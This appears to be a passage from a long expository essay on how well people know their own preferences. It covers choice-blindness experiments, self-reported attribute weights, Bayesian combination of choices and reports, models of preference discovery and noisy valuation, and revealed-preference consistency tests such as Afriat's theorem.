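Sauerland, Sagana and colleagues (2014), in *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children*, found a similar gap among 87 pupils aged 11 to 16. When the computer showed pupils a classroom chair they had rejected in place of the one they had chosen, about 10 per cent objected at once, but more than half identified the swap in a questionnaire afterwards. Pupils who believed their headmaster would use their answers to choose real furniture were no more likely to notice. Pupils with a stronger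 need for approval were no less likely to speak up, so a wish to please does not seem to explain why so few objected at once.

Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, designed two experiments to find out how often people notice that their choice has been swapped for another but don't mention it. In the first, 41 people made 30 choices between colour photographs on a computer. After eight of these choices, the computer showed them the rejected photograph for five seconds as if they had chosen it, and they then had to explain their choice. They mentioned 56 per cent of the swaps. Afterwards, the researchers revealed what they had done and asked participants to pick out the swapped pairs. Participants identified 83 per cent of the swaps they had not mentioned, and wrongly picked about 3 per cent of the other pairs.

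Ten of the 41 did not mention a swap during the experiment. Nine of these ten later said they had thought the wrong photographs were part of the experiment, and eight said they had given reasons for choosing the photograph on the screen. They knew what they had chosen but made up an explanation for a different choice because the task seemed to require it. People can therefore give fluent but false explanations even when their self-knowledge is good.

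In the second experiment, 23 people chose between black-and-white photographs of faces. They mentioned 60 per cent of the swaps, but later identified only 29 per cent of the rest. The 29 per cent may underestimate how many of these they noticed, because they also failed to identify almost half of the swaps they had mentioned. But some correct answers must have been guesses, since they wrongly picked 9 per cent of the pairs that had not changed.

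Grassi and colleagues also measured participants' pupils, which widen when people are surprised. They had usable recordings from 35 people in the first experiment and 21 in the second. In both, pupils were wider on average after a swap than after an ordinary choice, even when the participant didn't mention the swap. The researchers concluded that many people who seem to miss the swap have noticed it and kept quiet.

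The memory test strongly supports this conclusion for the colour photographs. The pupil measurements add less. Pupils also widen with mental effort, so wider pupils do not prove that someone was aware of a swap. The most informative swaps are those that people neither mentioned nor identified later. The first experiment had only 16 usable recordings of these, from 11 people, whose pupils were not reliably wider than after ordinary choices, but in the second experiment pupils were reliably wider after such swaps. The researchers found no difference in pupil size between swaps people mentioned and those they didn't, but with groups this small they could easily have missed a moderate one.

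These results don't tell us how many people noticed the card trick in 2005. Someone who sees the wrong picture on a computer can blame a programming error or a slip of the finger, but a photograph the experimenter has just slid across the table is harder to doubt. Grassi and colleagues accept that their findings may not fully apply to experiments that use physical photographs. Also, participants in their first experiment were guessing which photograph had scored higher in a competition, so they were not choosing purely by their own taste.

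### Reporting attribute weights

To notice a swap, a person has to remember one choice. Ana's friend wants to know something more general, such as how much she cares about space compared with her commute. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) tested this kind of knowledge directly in five studies with 1,144 people in total, all in the United States.

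In three of the studies, each participant made 100 choices between two homes to rent or two films. A table described the options by nine attributes, such as a home's size, its kitchen and the traffic nearby. Participants had to wait seven seconds before each choice. They were told to pay attention to how they chose, but not that they would have to report it. The homes were imaginary, but the films were real, and participants had to watch the trailer of one they had chosen.

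Participants then rated how much they had cared about each attribute and said which way their preference ran, for example towards larger or smaller homes. They also said whether they had used any of three shortcuts:

- deciding on a single attribute;
- giving equal weight to every attribute they considered;
- noting only which option was better on each attribute, and ignoring by how much.

Combining these shortcuts gives six possible methods of choosing, including the full method of weighing every attribute and adding up the results. For each participant, the researchers found the method and nine weights that best fitted the 100 choices, using the Boltzmann model to allow for random errors. When they tested this on simulated choosers, they recovered the weights almost perfectly and identified the shortcuts correctly in more than 80 per cent of cases.

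Only 40 per cent of the real participants used the full method. Morris and colleagues argue that studies in the 1970s and 1980s probably misjudged people's self-knowledge because they assumed that everyone used it. The table compares participants' reports with the results from their choices. "Homes 1" used the same pairs of homes for everyone, and "Homes 2" generated new pairs for each person.

| | Homes 1 | Homes 2 | Films |
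| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Number of participants | 237 | 251 | 235 |
| Average correlation between reported and fitted weights | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.57 |
| The same, without people who used only one attribute | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| Named the right method (17% by chance) | 35% | 36% | 47% |

About half of the participants in the studies of homes based their choices on a single attribute, and they only had to name it to get a correlation near 1. But participants who used several attributes were also accurate on average, so these easy cases don't explain the result.

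A correlation shows whether someone's reported weights follow the right pattern, but not whether they are the right size. If Ana reported every weight at half its true value, the correlation would still be 1. The researchers therefore also measured the average gap between reported and fitted weights. On a scale from −1 to 1, the gap was 0.13 and 0.12 for homes and 0.21 for films.

Gaps of this size can matter when a friend needs to know how someone would trade one attribute for another. Suppose Ana's weights are 0.6 for space and 0.3 for a short commute, so space counts twice as much. If she misreports each weight by 0.12 in opposite directions, her friend could conclude that space counts about 1.1 times as much, or 4 times as much, depending on the direction of the errors. Her friend would still learn which attribute matters more to her, but could choose badly between a slightly larger flat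 and a slightly closer one.

People were worse at reporting how they had combined the attributes. They named the right method two to three times as often as they would have by guessing, but most still named a wrong one.

The researchers also excluded 16 to 22 per cent of the people they recruited for these three studies, for reasons including inattention, misunderstanding the questions and giving contradictory answers about the direction of their preferences. They needed to remove careless answers, but they may also have removed some people who didn't know their own preferences, which would make the remaining participants look more accurate than people in general.

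The correlations were much higher than specialists expected. In a separate survey, 147 decision scientists read a description of the studies of homes and predicted an average correlation of 0.44. Only three predicted 0.80, and nobody predicted more. But on average they predicted that 36 per cent of participants would name the right method, which was almost exactly the actual share.

### Why the researchers paid observers

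Participants could have worked out their weights by looking back over their choices. If Ana remembers taking the larger flat nearly every time, she can conclude that size matters to her, but so can anyone who watched her choose. The comparison with observers tests whether people know something about themselves that others can't learn from their behaviour.

In the remaining two studies, Morris and colleagues therefore showed each of 421 observers all the choices that one earlier participant had made. The observers had to press the button for each choice themselves, and then reported that person's weights and method. They received a bonus for accuracy, which the people who made the choices had not. Unlike Nisbett and Bellows, the researchers compared each observer's answers with one person's choices, so averaging did not hide individual differences.

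The original participants were more accurate than observers in reporting their own weights. For homes, the average correlation was 0.80 for participants and about 0.63 for observers. For films, it was 0.57 for participants and about 0.32 for observers. Participants were also somewhat better at naming the method.

This is good evidence that people have some private knowledge of how they choose, but that knowledge need not come from introspection. A participant might remember flats she has lived in, or have long believed that she would hate a small home. She might also have decided at the start to choose by price, and then reported that plan without observing how she chose.

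Morris and colleagues think people's memories and beliefs about themselves probably don't explain the whole gap. People with more experience of choosing homes or films were no more accurate about their own weights, and observers were no more accurate about people who resembled them in characteristics such as age or gender. The second finding is weak evidence, because two people of the same age and gender can have very different beliefs about themselves.

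The researchers propose a better test, which is to influence people's choices in a way they could not have predicted and see whether they can report the change. The stocking experiment was close to such a test, and people failed it. People may therefore know their weights from plans and long experience of themselves but still overlook influences they have no reason to expect.

How Ana knows what she wants matters less to her friend. If Ana can say that she hates small flats, that is useful whether she observed it in herself today or learned it from years of living in one. But the accuracy of people's reports varied from almost perfect to worse than chance. Morris and colleagues found that accuracy depended partly on which method people used, how well the fitted model matched their choices and how well they understood the questions, though these factors explained at most about a quarter of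 the variation. None of the personal characteristics they measured, such as reasoning ability, reliably predicted accuracy. People who described themselves as insightful were no more accurate than others, so Ana's friend shouldn't trust Ana's answer more just because Ana considers herself self-aware.

### Whether giving reasons changes the preference

Asking people for their reasons may also change what they prefer. In Timothy Wilson and Jonathan Schooler's *Thinking Too Much* (1991), students tasted and rated several strawberry jams. Those who had to write down why they liked or disliked each one gave ratings that agreed less with those of expert tasters. Wilson and Schooler proposed that people write down the reasons that are easiest to put into words, then adjust their opinion to fit them.

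Agreement with experts is a doubtful measure of how good a preference is, since a student may like a jam that experts don't. But if the explanation is right, Ana's friend could get a misleading answer by pressing her for reasons. Ana can easily talk about floor space and travel times, so she might begin to give them more weight than the morning light in the kitchen, which she would find harder to justify.

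Wilson and Schooler's jam experiment does not show that people should avoid thinking about their choices. Ap Dijksterhuis and colleagues made a similar claim in 2006, that people choose better between complicated options after being distracted than after thinking carefully, but Mark Nieuwenstein and colleagues found no such advantage in a large replication in 2015. The failed replication does not refute the jam experiment, which compared people who wrote down their reasons with people who had not been asked to.

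Morris and colleagues asked their questions after the last choice, so the questions could not have changed the choices. A friend who wants to use both Ana's choices and her explanations could do the same.

### Which parts of a utility function people can report

The best evidence that people can partly inspect their own utility functions concerns the weights they give to an option's attributes. When the attributes are clearly labelled and people have just made many similar choices, most can say which attributes mattered to them, in which direction, and roughly how much. They are less reliable about the method they used to choose, and are often unaware of influences such as an object's position on a table.

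Unlike the participants, Ana chooses flats without a table of nine labelled attributes, and she may respond to something she has never put into words. Morris and colleagues could not test this, because participants only rated attributes already on the list. They think people may well find it harder to report an attribute's influence when the options don't present it so explicitly. People may also weight attributes differently for imaginary homes than for a home they had to live in.

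People also have little reason to hide what they want in a home or a film. But in the experiments by Stanley and colleagues, a third of the students put a negative weight on their partner's payoff, and probably few of them would have said so if asked. They might be embarrassed, or might never have admitted it to themselves. In Bibb Latané and John Darley's research on emergencies, which Nisbett and Wilson discuss, people were less likely to help someone in distress when others were present, but persistently denied that the others had affected them, however tactfully or bluntly the researchers asked.

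None of these experiments tests what people know about their lifelong aims, such as having children or doing work that matters to them. The method Morris and colleagues used would be hard to extend to such aims, because it needs about 100 similar choices to estimate one person's weights. Most people decide whether to have children only a few times, under different circumstances each time, so researchers don't have enough similar choices to check people's reports against.

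Even an accurate report may describe weights that the person doesn't endorse. Ana could correctly say that she chose flats mostly by their kitchens, and add that she wishes she had paid more attention to the commute. If she asks a friend to choose a flat for her, the friend also needs to know whether she wants them to use those weights. Morris and colleagues judged a report correct if it matched how the person had chosen. They also asked participants which methods people should use to make such choices, but their paper does not analyse the answers.

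## Combining choices and self-reports

At β = 2, Ana's four choices made it 92 per cent probable that commute has a weight of 0.8, but she tells her friend that space matters more to her than commute. Bayes' rule applies to statements as well as choices, so the friend can combine the two by estimating how often such statements are right.

Suppose people are right 80 per cent of the time when they say which of two features matters more to them. There is then a 20 per cent chance that Ana would say space if commute matters more to her, and an 80 per cent chance if space does. Her statement that space matters more therefore divides the odds in favour of commute by four, from the 11 to 1 inferred from her choices to 2.75 to 1, a probability of 73 per cent. If such reports are right 95 per cent of the time, her statement divides the odds by 19 and the probability falls to 37 per cent.

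The friend's view of how reliably Ana chooses matters just as much. The table gives the probability that commute weighs 0.8 once the friend has used both the choices and the report:

| How often such reports are right | Choices at β = 2 | Choices at β = 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 92% | 65% |
| 80% | 73% | 31% |
| 95% | 37% | 9% |

A report that is right half the time adds no information. One that is right 80 per cent of the time provides as much evidence as 1.2 choices when β is 2 and 4.6 choices when β is 0.5. Asking people about their goals is therefore most useful when they choose erratically (low β).

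Using a single error rate means assuming that people err equally often in both directions. But space is easy to talk about, so perhaps 95 per cent of people who care more about space say so, while 45 per cent of those who care more about their commute also say space. Ana's answer of space then lowers the probability that she cares more about her commute only from 92 to 84 per cent, because both groups often give that answer. If she had said commute, the probability would have risen to 99 per cent.

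When weights can take any value, the friend needs to know how large the errors typically are. Suppose Ana's choices suggest a commute weight of 0.7, give or take 0.1, and she reports 0.3, give or take 0.2. If both errors follow a bell curve and the friend knows nothing else about her weight, the best estimate is an average in which each number counts in proportion to one over the square of its typical error. The choices therefore count four times as much as the report, and the estimate is 0.62.

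### When reports and choices share an error

These calculations assume that the errors in Ana's choices and in her report are independent, but they may have a common cause. Suppose there is a one in four chance that rail strikes made Ana choose and talk that week as if commute weighed 0.8, whatever her usual weights. Her four choices at β = 2 then make it only 76 per cent probable that her usual commute weight is 0.8. If she also said that commute mattered more, and such reports are right 80 per cent of the time, the probability would rise to 79 per cent. Without the possible strikes, the same report would have raised it from 92 to 98 per cent.

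More evidence from that week could not raise the friend's confidence above 80 per cent, because someone who cares more about space would produce the same evidence one time in four. Asking Ana again a month later would help more than asking her ten more questions the same day.

Ana might also work out her answer from her choices. If she remembers taking type A three times and concludes that she must hate commuting, her friend learns nothing new from her report. Suppose half of people answer this way, and the rest consult their tastes and are right 80 per cent of the time. A report that agrees with the choices then raises the probability only from 92 to 94 per cent. But a report that disagrees still lowers it from 92 to 73 per cent, because nobody who was just describing their choices would have given it. Ana's answer contradicts her choices, so her friend has no reason to discount it for this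 kind of copying.

### Measuring the error rate without seeing the true weights

Researchers cannot observe people's true weights, so they cannot check self-reports against them directly. Many studies of choice treat people's ratings as their true values and enter them directly into a model. *Sources of confidence in value-based choice* objects that experimenters have only limited access to the values people use, and treats each valuation as an estimate the person forms from noisy internal signals. Morris and colleagues compared reports with weights fitted to choices, but fitted weights also contain errors.

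With three sources of evidence about each person, researchers can estimate the accuracy of all three from how often they agree. Suppose they record, for many renters, which of two features the renter says matters more, which one the renter's choices favour, and which one the renter's partner names. Let a source's edge be twice its accuracy minus 1, so that guessing has an edge of 0 and perfect accuracy an edge of 1. If the errors are independent, and each source is equally accurate whichever feature matters more, then for any two sources

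2 × (how often they agree) − 1 = edge of one × edge of the other

Suppose self-reports agree with choices 74 per cent of the time and with partners 62 per cent of the time, and choices agree with partners 66 per cent of the time. Doubling each rate and subtracting 1 gives the product of the two sources' edges, which is 0.48, 0.24 and 0.32 respectively. The squared edge of the self-reports is 0.48 × 0.24 / 0.32 = 0.36, so their edge is 0.6 and they are right 80 per cent of the time.

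An edge of −0.6 has the same square as an edge of 0.6, so the agreement rates would be identical if all three sources were usually wrong. Researchers therefore have to assume that people are right more often than not. The same kind of assumption rules out the possibility that Ana reliably picks what she hates.

The method also fails if the sources share errors. If partners often repeat what the renter has told them, their answers might match the renter's reports 74 per cent of the time. The researchers would then conclude that the reports are right 92 per cent of the time, although they are no more accurate than before. Even a correct figure is an average over many people, and some people know themselves much better than others.

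### When working out one's tastes takes effort

Ana's accuracy may also depend on how much she has thought about the question. Ergin and Sarver (2010), in *A Unique Costly Contemplation Representation*, model someone who is unsure of her tastes but can work them out by thinking, at a cost. The value to her of a menu A is

V(A) = max over G of { E[ max over *p* in A of E[U(*p*) | G] ] − *c*(G) }

Here *p* is an option, U(*p*) is its uncertain utility, G is a way of thinking about her tastes, and *c*(G) is the effort that takes. After thinking, she picks the option that seems best. The formula averages that option's expected utility over everything she might find out, then subtracts the effort. She chooses the way of thinking that gives the highest total.

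The model predicts an aversion to planning for situations that may not arise. In Ergin and Sarver's example, a coin toss decides whether someone eats at a seafood restaurant, which serves tuna and salmon, or at a steak restaurant, which serves filet mignon and ribeye. She can choose a dish for each restaurant before the toss or wait and choose one afterwards. Suppose that working out which of two dishes she prefers improves her meal by 4 points on average and takes effort worth 3 points. After the toss, thinking brings a net gain of 1 point. Before the toss, thinking about the fish takes the same effort but improves her meal only half the time, so the average improvement is 2 points, which is less than the effort. She therefore prefers to wait. Someone who knew her tastes, or could discover them without effort, would not mind when she chose.

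A person's choices between menus don't fully reveal how she thinks, because different accounts of what she is unsure about can lead to the same choices. Ergin and Sarver prove that the choices do determine a simpler version of the model, which lists the sets of tastes she could arrive at, weighted by how likely and how strong the tastes are, and the effort each set requires.

The model assumes that thinking reveals tastes without shifting them on average. This assumption is false if writing down reasons changes what people like, as Wilson and Schooler proposed after their jam experiment. The model also excludes regret and temptation, because it assumes that an extra option never makes a menu worse.

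If Ana is like the person in this model, she has little reason to think hard about a question when nothing depends on her answer. Her answer may be less accurate than the one she would give on the day she signs a lease. If so, the error rate from a casual survey would understate how well she can know herself.

### When the signals of value are noisy

Even careful thought may not give Ana an exact value. Khaw, Li and Woodford (2020), in *Cognitive Imprecision and Small-Stakes Risk Aversion*, start from research on how people judge numbers at a glance. When people estimate how many dots are in a cloud, their errors grow roughly in proportion to the number. The model assumes that people also represent sums of money this way when they make a quick judgement. A sum X produces an internal signal

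*r* = log X + noise

where the noise has standard deviation ν. The person also knows roughly which sums tend to come up, and σ is the standard deviation of the logarithms of those sums. Her best estimate of X is then

exp(*a* + *kr*), with *k* = σ² / (σ² + ν²)

where *a* is a constant. Because *k* is less than 1, her estimates lean towards the sums she is used to, so large sums seem smaller than they are and small ones larger.

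Suppose she can have a sum C for certain or a sum X with probability *p*, and takes whichever seems to pay more on average. She gambles with probability

Φ( [log(X/C) − (1/*k*) log(1/*p*)] / (√2 ν) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability. If *k* is 0.9, an even chance has to pay $10.80 before she is indifferent between it and a certain $5, although $10 would be a fair prize. She looks averse to risk but cares only about how much money she gets on average. A modeller who used the Boltzmann model with exact payoffs would attribute to her a dislike of risk that she doesn't have.

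The formula contains only the ratio of X to C, so it predicts that multiplying both sums by the same number will not affect how often people gamble. Khaw and colleagues tested this on 20 students, who each made several hundred choices between a guaranteed sum, from $5.55 to $31.40, and a 58 per cent chance of a larger one. How often the students gambled depended almost entirely on the ratio, with some deviation at $31.40. This supports the formula, but someone with no misperception and a suitably curved utility function for gains could show the same pattern.

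Evidence that noise and caution are correlated distinguishes the explanations better. Khaw and colleagues cite a study by Garcia and colleagues in which people with less precise representations of numbers chose more randomly and avoided risk more.

de Hollander, Grueschow and colleagues (2026), in *Rapid changes in risk attitudes originate from Bayesian inference on parietal magnitude*, varied the noise within each person. They showed 30 people a certain payoff and a 55 per cent chance of a larger one, one after the other, so that people had to hold the first in memory. If memory adds noise, the first payoff should lean more towards the average. The researchers measured attitudes to risk on a scale where 55 per cent is neutral and lower figures mean avoiding risk. When the gamble came first, the average fell from 58 per cent for the smallest payoffs to 37 per cent for the largest. The 58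 is not clearly different from neutral, but reversing the order made a detectable difference at every size of payoff. Brain scans also showed that people chose less consistently, and were further from neutral, when the brain's representation of the first payoff was noisier. These correlations fit the account well, though they don't prove that the noise caused the choices.

If Ana relies on the same noisy signals to choose a flat and to describe her tastes, her choices and reports will share a bias towards what she is used to.

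### When people learn their tastes by trying things

Some tastes can't be found by thinking, as Simon remarked about cheese. In the model by Cooke (2017), in *Preference discovery and experimentation*, a person learns how much she likes something by consuming it, which can make it worth trying options that look worse. Suppose bread has a utility of 65, and a new fruit is equally likely to have a utility of 45 or 75. On average the fruit is worth only 60. With *n* meals left, the two plans have these totals:

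- Always eat bread: 65*n*
- Try the fruit, then eat whichever is better: 60 + 70(*n* − 1)

With one meal left she should take the bread, and with three or more she should try the fruit.

Delaney, Jacobson and Moenig (2019), in *Preference Discovery*, ran an online experiment to find out which tastes people never learn. Each of 646 participants spent a small budget in each of 10 or 20 rounds on bread and nine imaginary fruits, and earned money in proportion to

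*u* = 65*x*₁ + *v*₂*x*₂ + … + *v*₁₀*x*₁₀

where each *x* is an amount and each *v* is the true value of a fruit, between 50 and 80. Participants saw only a guess at each value, which was wrong by up to 25 or 49 points. Once they bought a fruit, the software replaced the guess with the true value.

Delaney and colleagues predicted that people would become too pessimistic about fruits. Someone who sees a guess of 75 for a fruit worth 55 will probably buy it and find out, but if the guess is too low, they may never buy the fruit, so that error remains. The experimenters had set the true values, so they could check the prediction directly, and it was correct. Participants reversed their choices mostly in the early rounds and learned most of the values, but not all. Their losses from fruits they hadn't tried fell over time and then levelled off above zero.

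The experiment shows how people decide what to try when tastes are fixed and one purchase reveals them completely. It doesn't test whether real tastes are like that. After a month in a flat, Ana may still know little about how she would feel after a year.

In *A Theory of Preference Discovery* (2025), the same three economists conclude that people's choices eventually settle, but not necessarily on what they would like best. People are less likely to learn their taste for things that are rare or expensive, that they must buy in large quantities, or that make a bad first impression. A flat in the suburbs could meet all these conditions. If Ana has never lived in one, she may consistently avoid the suburbs and sincerely say she would hate them, even though she would like living there.

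### Inferring what a learner wants

An observer can still infer something about people's tastes from their behaviour while they are learning what they like. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Karim Abdel Sadek and colleagues describe a service that recommends films to someone still finding out which genres they like. If the viewer is one of the no-regret learners discussed earlier, the service can infer only their favourite genre.

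In the proof, a viewer picks thrillers every time. The viewer loses nothing by this, whether thrillers are worth 1 and everything else is worth 0, or all genres are equally good. Their behaviour is identical in both cases, so the service can't learn from any amount of such data whether they would mind watching a comedy. It can still recommend well by offering whatever genre the viewer chose last, because its total loss then exceeds the viewer's by at most the value of one mistake.

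If the viewer instead follows the Boltzmann model, and their estimates of the genres approach the truth, the service can use the formula

utility of a genre = (1/β) × log(share of films from that genre) + constant

With β = 1, someone who watches 60 per cent thrillers, 30 per cent comedies and 10 per cent horror values thrillers 0.69 more than comedies, and comedies 1.10 more than horror. The viewer's early experiments distort these shares, but less so as the record grows. The accuracy guarantee is weak for genres the viewer rarely picks, and the service has to know β. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also conjecture that a predictor could learn to predict a Boltzmann learner's eventual choice probabilities with an average error that shrinks towards zero.

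Both results require the learner to keep improving until their mistakes become negligible. Delaney and colleagues found that people may stop too early, in which case the observer will learn their mistaken tastes. A self-report can help when choices don't reveal a preference, since the viewer who always picks thrillers can say whether they dislike comedies. But a self-report can't correct a mistake the viewer hasn't discovered.

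### Proposals a person can evaluate

Ana's friend could also suggest flats and see whether she accepts them. Her answers are easy to misread, because she may reject a good flat that she finds too hard to assess. *Propose to Learn, Learn to Propose* (Zhu, Katt and Kaski, 2026) studies this problem for AI assistants that propose changes to a person's code, text or designs. A user might reject a large revision of a program because checking it would take too long, and accept a smaller one that improves the program less.

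In their model, the probability that the user accepts a proposal is

1 / (1 + exp(−β[gain − ρ × *g*(*d*)]))

The gain is how much better the proposal is than the present state by the user's own values. The distance *d* is how far the proposal differs from the present state, and *g*(*d*) is how hard such a difference is to evaluate. ρ sets how much this difficulty affects a particular user's choice. When ρ = 0, the model reduces to the Boltzmann model for a choice between two options.

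An assistant that doesn't know ρ can learn it from the user's answers to its proposals. Zhu and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, the single most informative proposal about ρ is one the user will probably reject. In their example, β is 1, ρ is 0.5, the gain equals *d*, and *g*(*d*) is *d* squared. The user accepts a proposal at distance 2 half the time, but the most informative distance is about 3, where they accept less than one proposal in five. The answer is harder to predict at distance 2, but a change in ρ affects the user's decision much more at distance 3.

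Zhu and colleagues tested an assistant that considers how each possible answer would improve its next proposal. In one simulation, the user wanted to reach the end of one of four branching paths, and the assistant had five proposals to get them there. When proposals were hard to evaluate, it succeeded in 51.5 per cent of runs. An assistant that also learned about the user, but planned only one proposal ahead, succeeded in 21.5 per cent. One that knew the user's values and limits from the start succeeded in 99 per cent. When proposals were easier to evaluate, planning further ahead did not help.

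The simulated users followed exactly the formula the assistant assumed, so these figures don't show how well the assistant would help real people. How hard a proposal is to evaluate also depends on more than its distance from the present state. Still, Ana's friend should not count every refusal as a dislike. When Ana turns down a flat, it would help to ask whether she disliked it or couldn't tell.

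### Discovering values or changing them

So far, Ana's tastes have been fixed facts that she only partly knows. The AI alignment theorists John Wentworth and David Lorell suggest that people learn such facts by holding beliefs about their own values and using feelings of reward or displeasure as evidence to update those beliefs. For example, when someone says "I thought I wanted this, but it was disappointing", it sounds like they are correcting a mistaken belief about what they value.

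In one example, someone tries escamoles, likes the taste, and concludes that they are good. The person then hears that escamoles are ant larvae, feels disgusted, and values them less. After hearing that they are healthy, the person values them more, without any new feeling. The person then reflects that the disgust may come from an automatic aversion to insects and partly disregards it.

The last step is ordinary causal reasoning. Suppose Ana feels uneasy while viewing a flat. Before taking the feeling into account, she gives a 50 per cent chance that she dislikes flats of that kind and, independently, a 20 per cent chance that she is getting a headache. If either would make her uneasy and nothing else would, her unease raises the probability that she dislikes such flats to 83 per cent. If she then notices that she has a headache, the probability falls back to 50 per cent, because the headache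 already explains the feeling. The account therefore predicts that people will discount a feeling once they find another cause for it.

One reader objected that someone who tries a thing and finds it disappointing has learned about the thing, not about their values. The reader also argued that when someone stops wanting what they wanted as a teenager, their values have changed, and they haven't discovered what they valued all along. Wentworth and Lorell replied that they were describing how people reason, and that people can reason as though they had fixed values whether or not they do.

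This reply defends the psychological claim but concedes much of the objection. Another reader pointed out that someone who loves singing but finds it meaningless when ill could treat the illness as interference or say that they value singing only when well, and their feelings fit both descriptions. Wentworth accepted that even complete evidence may leave some uncertainty about a person's values, so two people with the same feelings could reach different conclusions from different starting assumptions.

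There is evidence that people's values really do change over short periods. *Value construction through sequential sampling explains serial dependencies in decision making* reports that the values people placed on snacks shifted within a single session, and that these shifting values predicted choices and response times better than the values people had stated. The researchers inferred the shifts from the sequence of choices, so the better prediction of response times is stronger evidence than the better prediction of choices. They suggest that people partly construct a value while deciding and carry it over into later decisions.

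If this happens with flats too, what Ana said in March may have been correct even if her choice in May didn't match it. Counting every mismatch as a mistake would overstate how often her reports are wrong. Her friend can reduce this problem by asking her close to the time of the choice. A flat that Ana would come to love only after living in it is a harder case. By picking it for her, the friend might be satisfying a fixed taste she hasn't discovered yet, or might be choosing new tastes for her if living there would change her.

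## Testing the model against consistency and new choices

Ana's friend has assumed in every inference so far that Ana has a stable utility function. The friend can test this assumption directly by checking whether any such function fits all of Ana's choices. After choosing a particular function and rationality model, the friend can also test whether together they predict choices that the friend did not use to estimate them.

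### Afriat's theorem

Suppose Ana spends £9 a week on rice and lentils. In the first week rice costs £2 a bag and lentils cost £1, and she buys four bags of rice and one of lentils. In the second week the prices are the other way round, and she buys one bag of rice and four of lentils.

Suppose a shopper pays £9 for bundle A in the first week, when bundle B costs £6. She seems to prefer A, since she could have bought B for less. In the second week she pays £9 for B, when A costs £6, so by the same reasoning she seems to prefer B. No utility function can fit both choices, because it would have to give each bundle a higher number than the other.

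This argument assumes that Ana would always like more of something. Without that assumption, any purchases would pass the test, because a utility function that gives every bundle the same number fits them all (Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah, 2024, *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles*).

With more purchases, a contradiction can involve several steps, with A revealed better than B, B better than C, and C better than A. The generalised axiom of revealed preference (GARP) rules out any such cycle in which at least one rejected bundle was strictly cheaper than the one chosen over it. The economist Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that a finite set of purchases satisfies GARP if and only if the purchases can all be explained by a utility function that increases with every good.

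To find such a function, we look for two numbers for each purchase *t*: the utility *u*ₜ of the bundle, and a positive number λₜ for how much utility an extra pound was worth at the time. For every pair of purchases *s* and *t*, they must satisfy

*u*ₛ ≤ *u*ₜ + λₜ × (cost of bundle *s* at the prices of *t* − amount spent at *t*)

In Ana's case, this requires *u*₂ ≤ *u*₁ − 3λ₁ and *u*₁ ≤ *u*₂ − 3λ₂. Each utility would have to be lower than the other, so there is no solution.

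Now suppose Ana had bought more of whichever food was cheaper, with one bag of rice and four of lentils in the first week and the reverse in the second. She would have spent £6 each week, and the other week's bundle would have cost £9. The conditions become *u*₂ ≤ *u*₁ + 3λ₁ and *u*₁ ≤ *u*₂ + 3λ₂, which hold if both utilities are 6 and both λs are 1. The utility of any other bundle is the smaller of the formula's right-hand sides for the two weeks, which here are 2 × rice + lentils and rice + 2 × lentils.

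Many other functions would fit these two purchases equally well. Krishnamurthy (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization*, therefore recommends estimating the whole set of functions that fit and using it to predict a range of future choices. Suppose both foods now cost £1 and Ana has £5, just enough for either of her earlier bundles. If she is consistent, she will buy at least one bag of each, and any such mixture is compatible with her earlier purchases. Buying half a bag of rice and four and a half of lentils, for example, would be inconsistent, because that bundle would have cost £5.50 in the first week, when she instead spent £6 on a bundle she can still afford now.

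### Measuring the size of a contradiction

A person fails GARP if their choices contradict each other even once, however slightly. Afriat's efficiency index measures how serious the contradictions are. We choose a number *e* between 0 and 1, and count bundle A as revealed better than B only if B cost no more than *e* times what the person spent on A. The index is the largest *e* at which the purchases satisfy GARP.

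In Ana's original purchases, the rejected bundle cost £6 and she spent £9. The contradiction remains as long as 9*e* is greater than 6, so the index is 6/9, or 0.67. *Rationalizability, Cost-Rationalizability, and Afriat's Efficiency Index* (2024) interprets the index as a measure of wasted money. Whatever increasing utility function we give Ana, in at least one week she paid £9 for a bundle when £6 would have bought one at least as good. An index of 1 normally means there are no contradictions, although *Revealed Rationality* (2026) notes that GARP can still fail when a rejected bundle cost exactly what the person spent.

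*Who Is (More) Rational?* (Choi, Kariv and colleagues, 2014) measured the index for 1,182 Dutch adults. In each of 25 rounds, participants divided points between a red and a blue account, knowing that the computer would pay out one of the two at random. The exchange rate between the accounts changed from round to round, like the prices of rice and lentils. The average index was 0.88. The choices of 23 per cent of participants contained no contradictions, and 45 per cent had an index above 0.95.

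Younger participants and those with more education or income were more consistent on average. Households also tended to be wealthier if the person managing their finances was more consistent. A one-standard-deviation increase in the consistency index went with 15 to 19 per cent more wealth, even after the researchers adjusted for income, education and other differences. They concluded that the experiment measures an ability to make good decisions that people also use outside it.

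The evidence for such a general ability is mixed. *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?* (2025) tracked the meat and vegetable purchases of 6,144 supermarket customers for two years, and 1,055 of them also made 22 investment decisions in an experiment. Their consistency in the supermarket was not correlated with their consistency in the experiment. So a friend who learns that Ana shops consistently should not assume she chooses flats consistently.

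### Why random choices matter

Passing a consistency test is informative only if someone without stable preferences would probably fail it. Suppose Ana had spent her £9 each week by picking a random point on the budget line. In the first week she could have bought anything from no rice to four and a half bags, and a contradiction was possible only if she bought more than three, which has a probability of one-third. In the second week the same is true of lentils. A contradiction requires both, so its probability is one-ninth, and a random shopper would pass the test eight times out of nine.

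If Ana's budget had changed but prices had not, she would have passed the consistency test whatever she bought. She could afford the earlier bundle with the larger budget, but could not have afforded the later bundle with the smaller one, so her choices can't reveal a preference for each bundle over the other.

The experiment by Choi and colleagues was much more demanding. They simulated 25,000 people choosing at random in 25 rounds. All of them violated GARP, and their average index was 0.66. More than half of the real participants scored above 0.925, compared with about 5 per cent of the simulated ones. This is good evidence that most participants were not choosing at random.

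A high index isn't evidence that someone chose well. Someone who puts every point in the red account is perfectly consistent, with an index of 1, because they maximise red points. But the two accounts are equally likely to pay out, so whenever red points are more expensive, this person could put everything in blue and have the same chance of a larger prize. To detect such choices, Choi and colleagues added a copy of each decision to the data with the colours swapped. A person who cares only about money should be consistent across the original and swapped decisions. With the copies included, the average index fell from 0.88 to 0.73.

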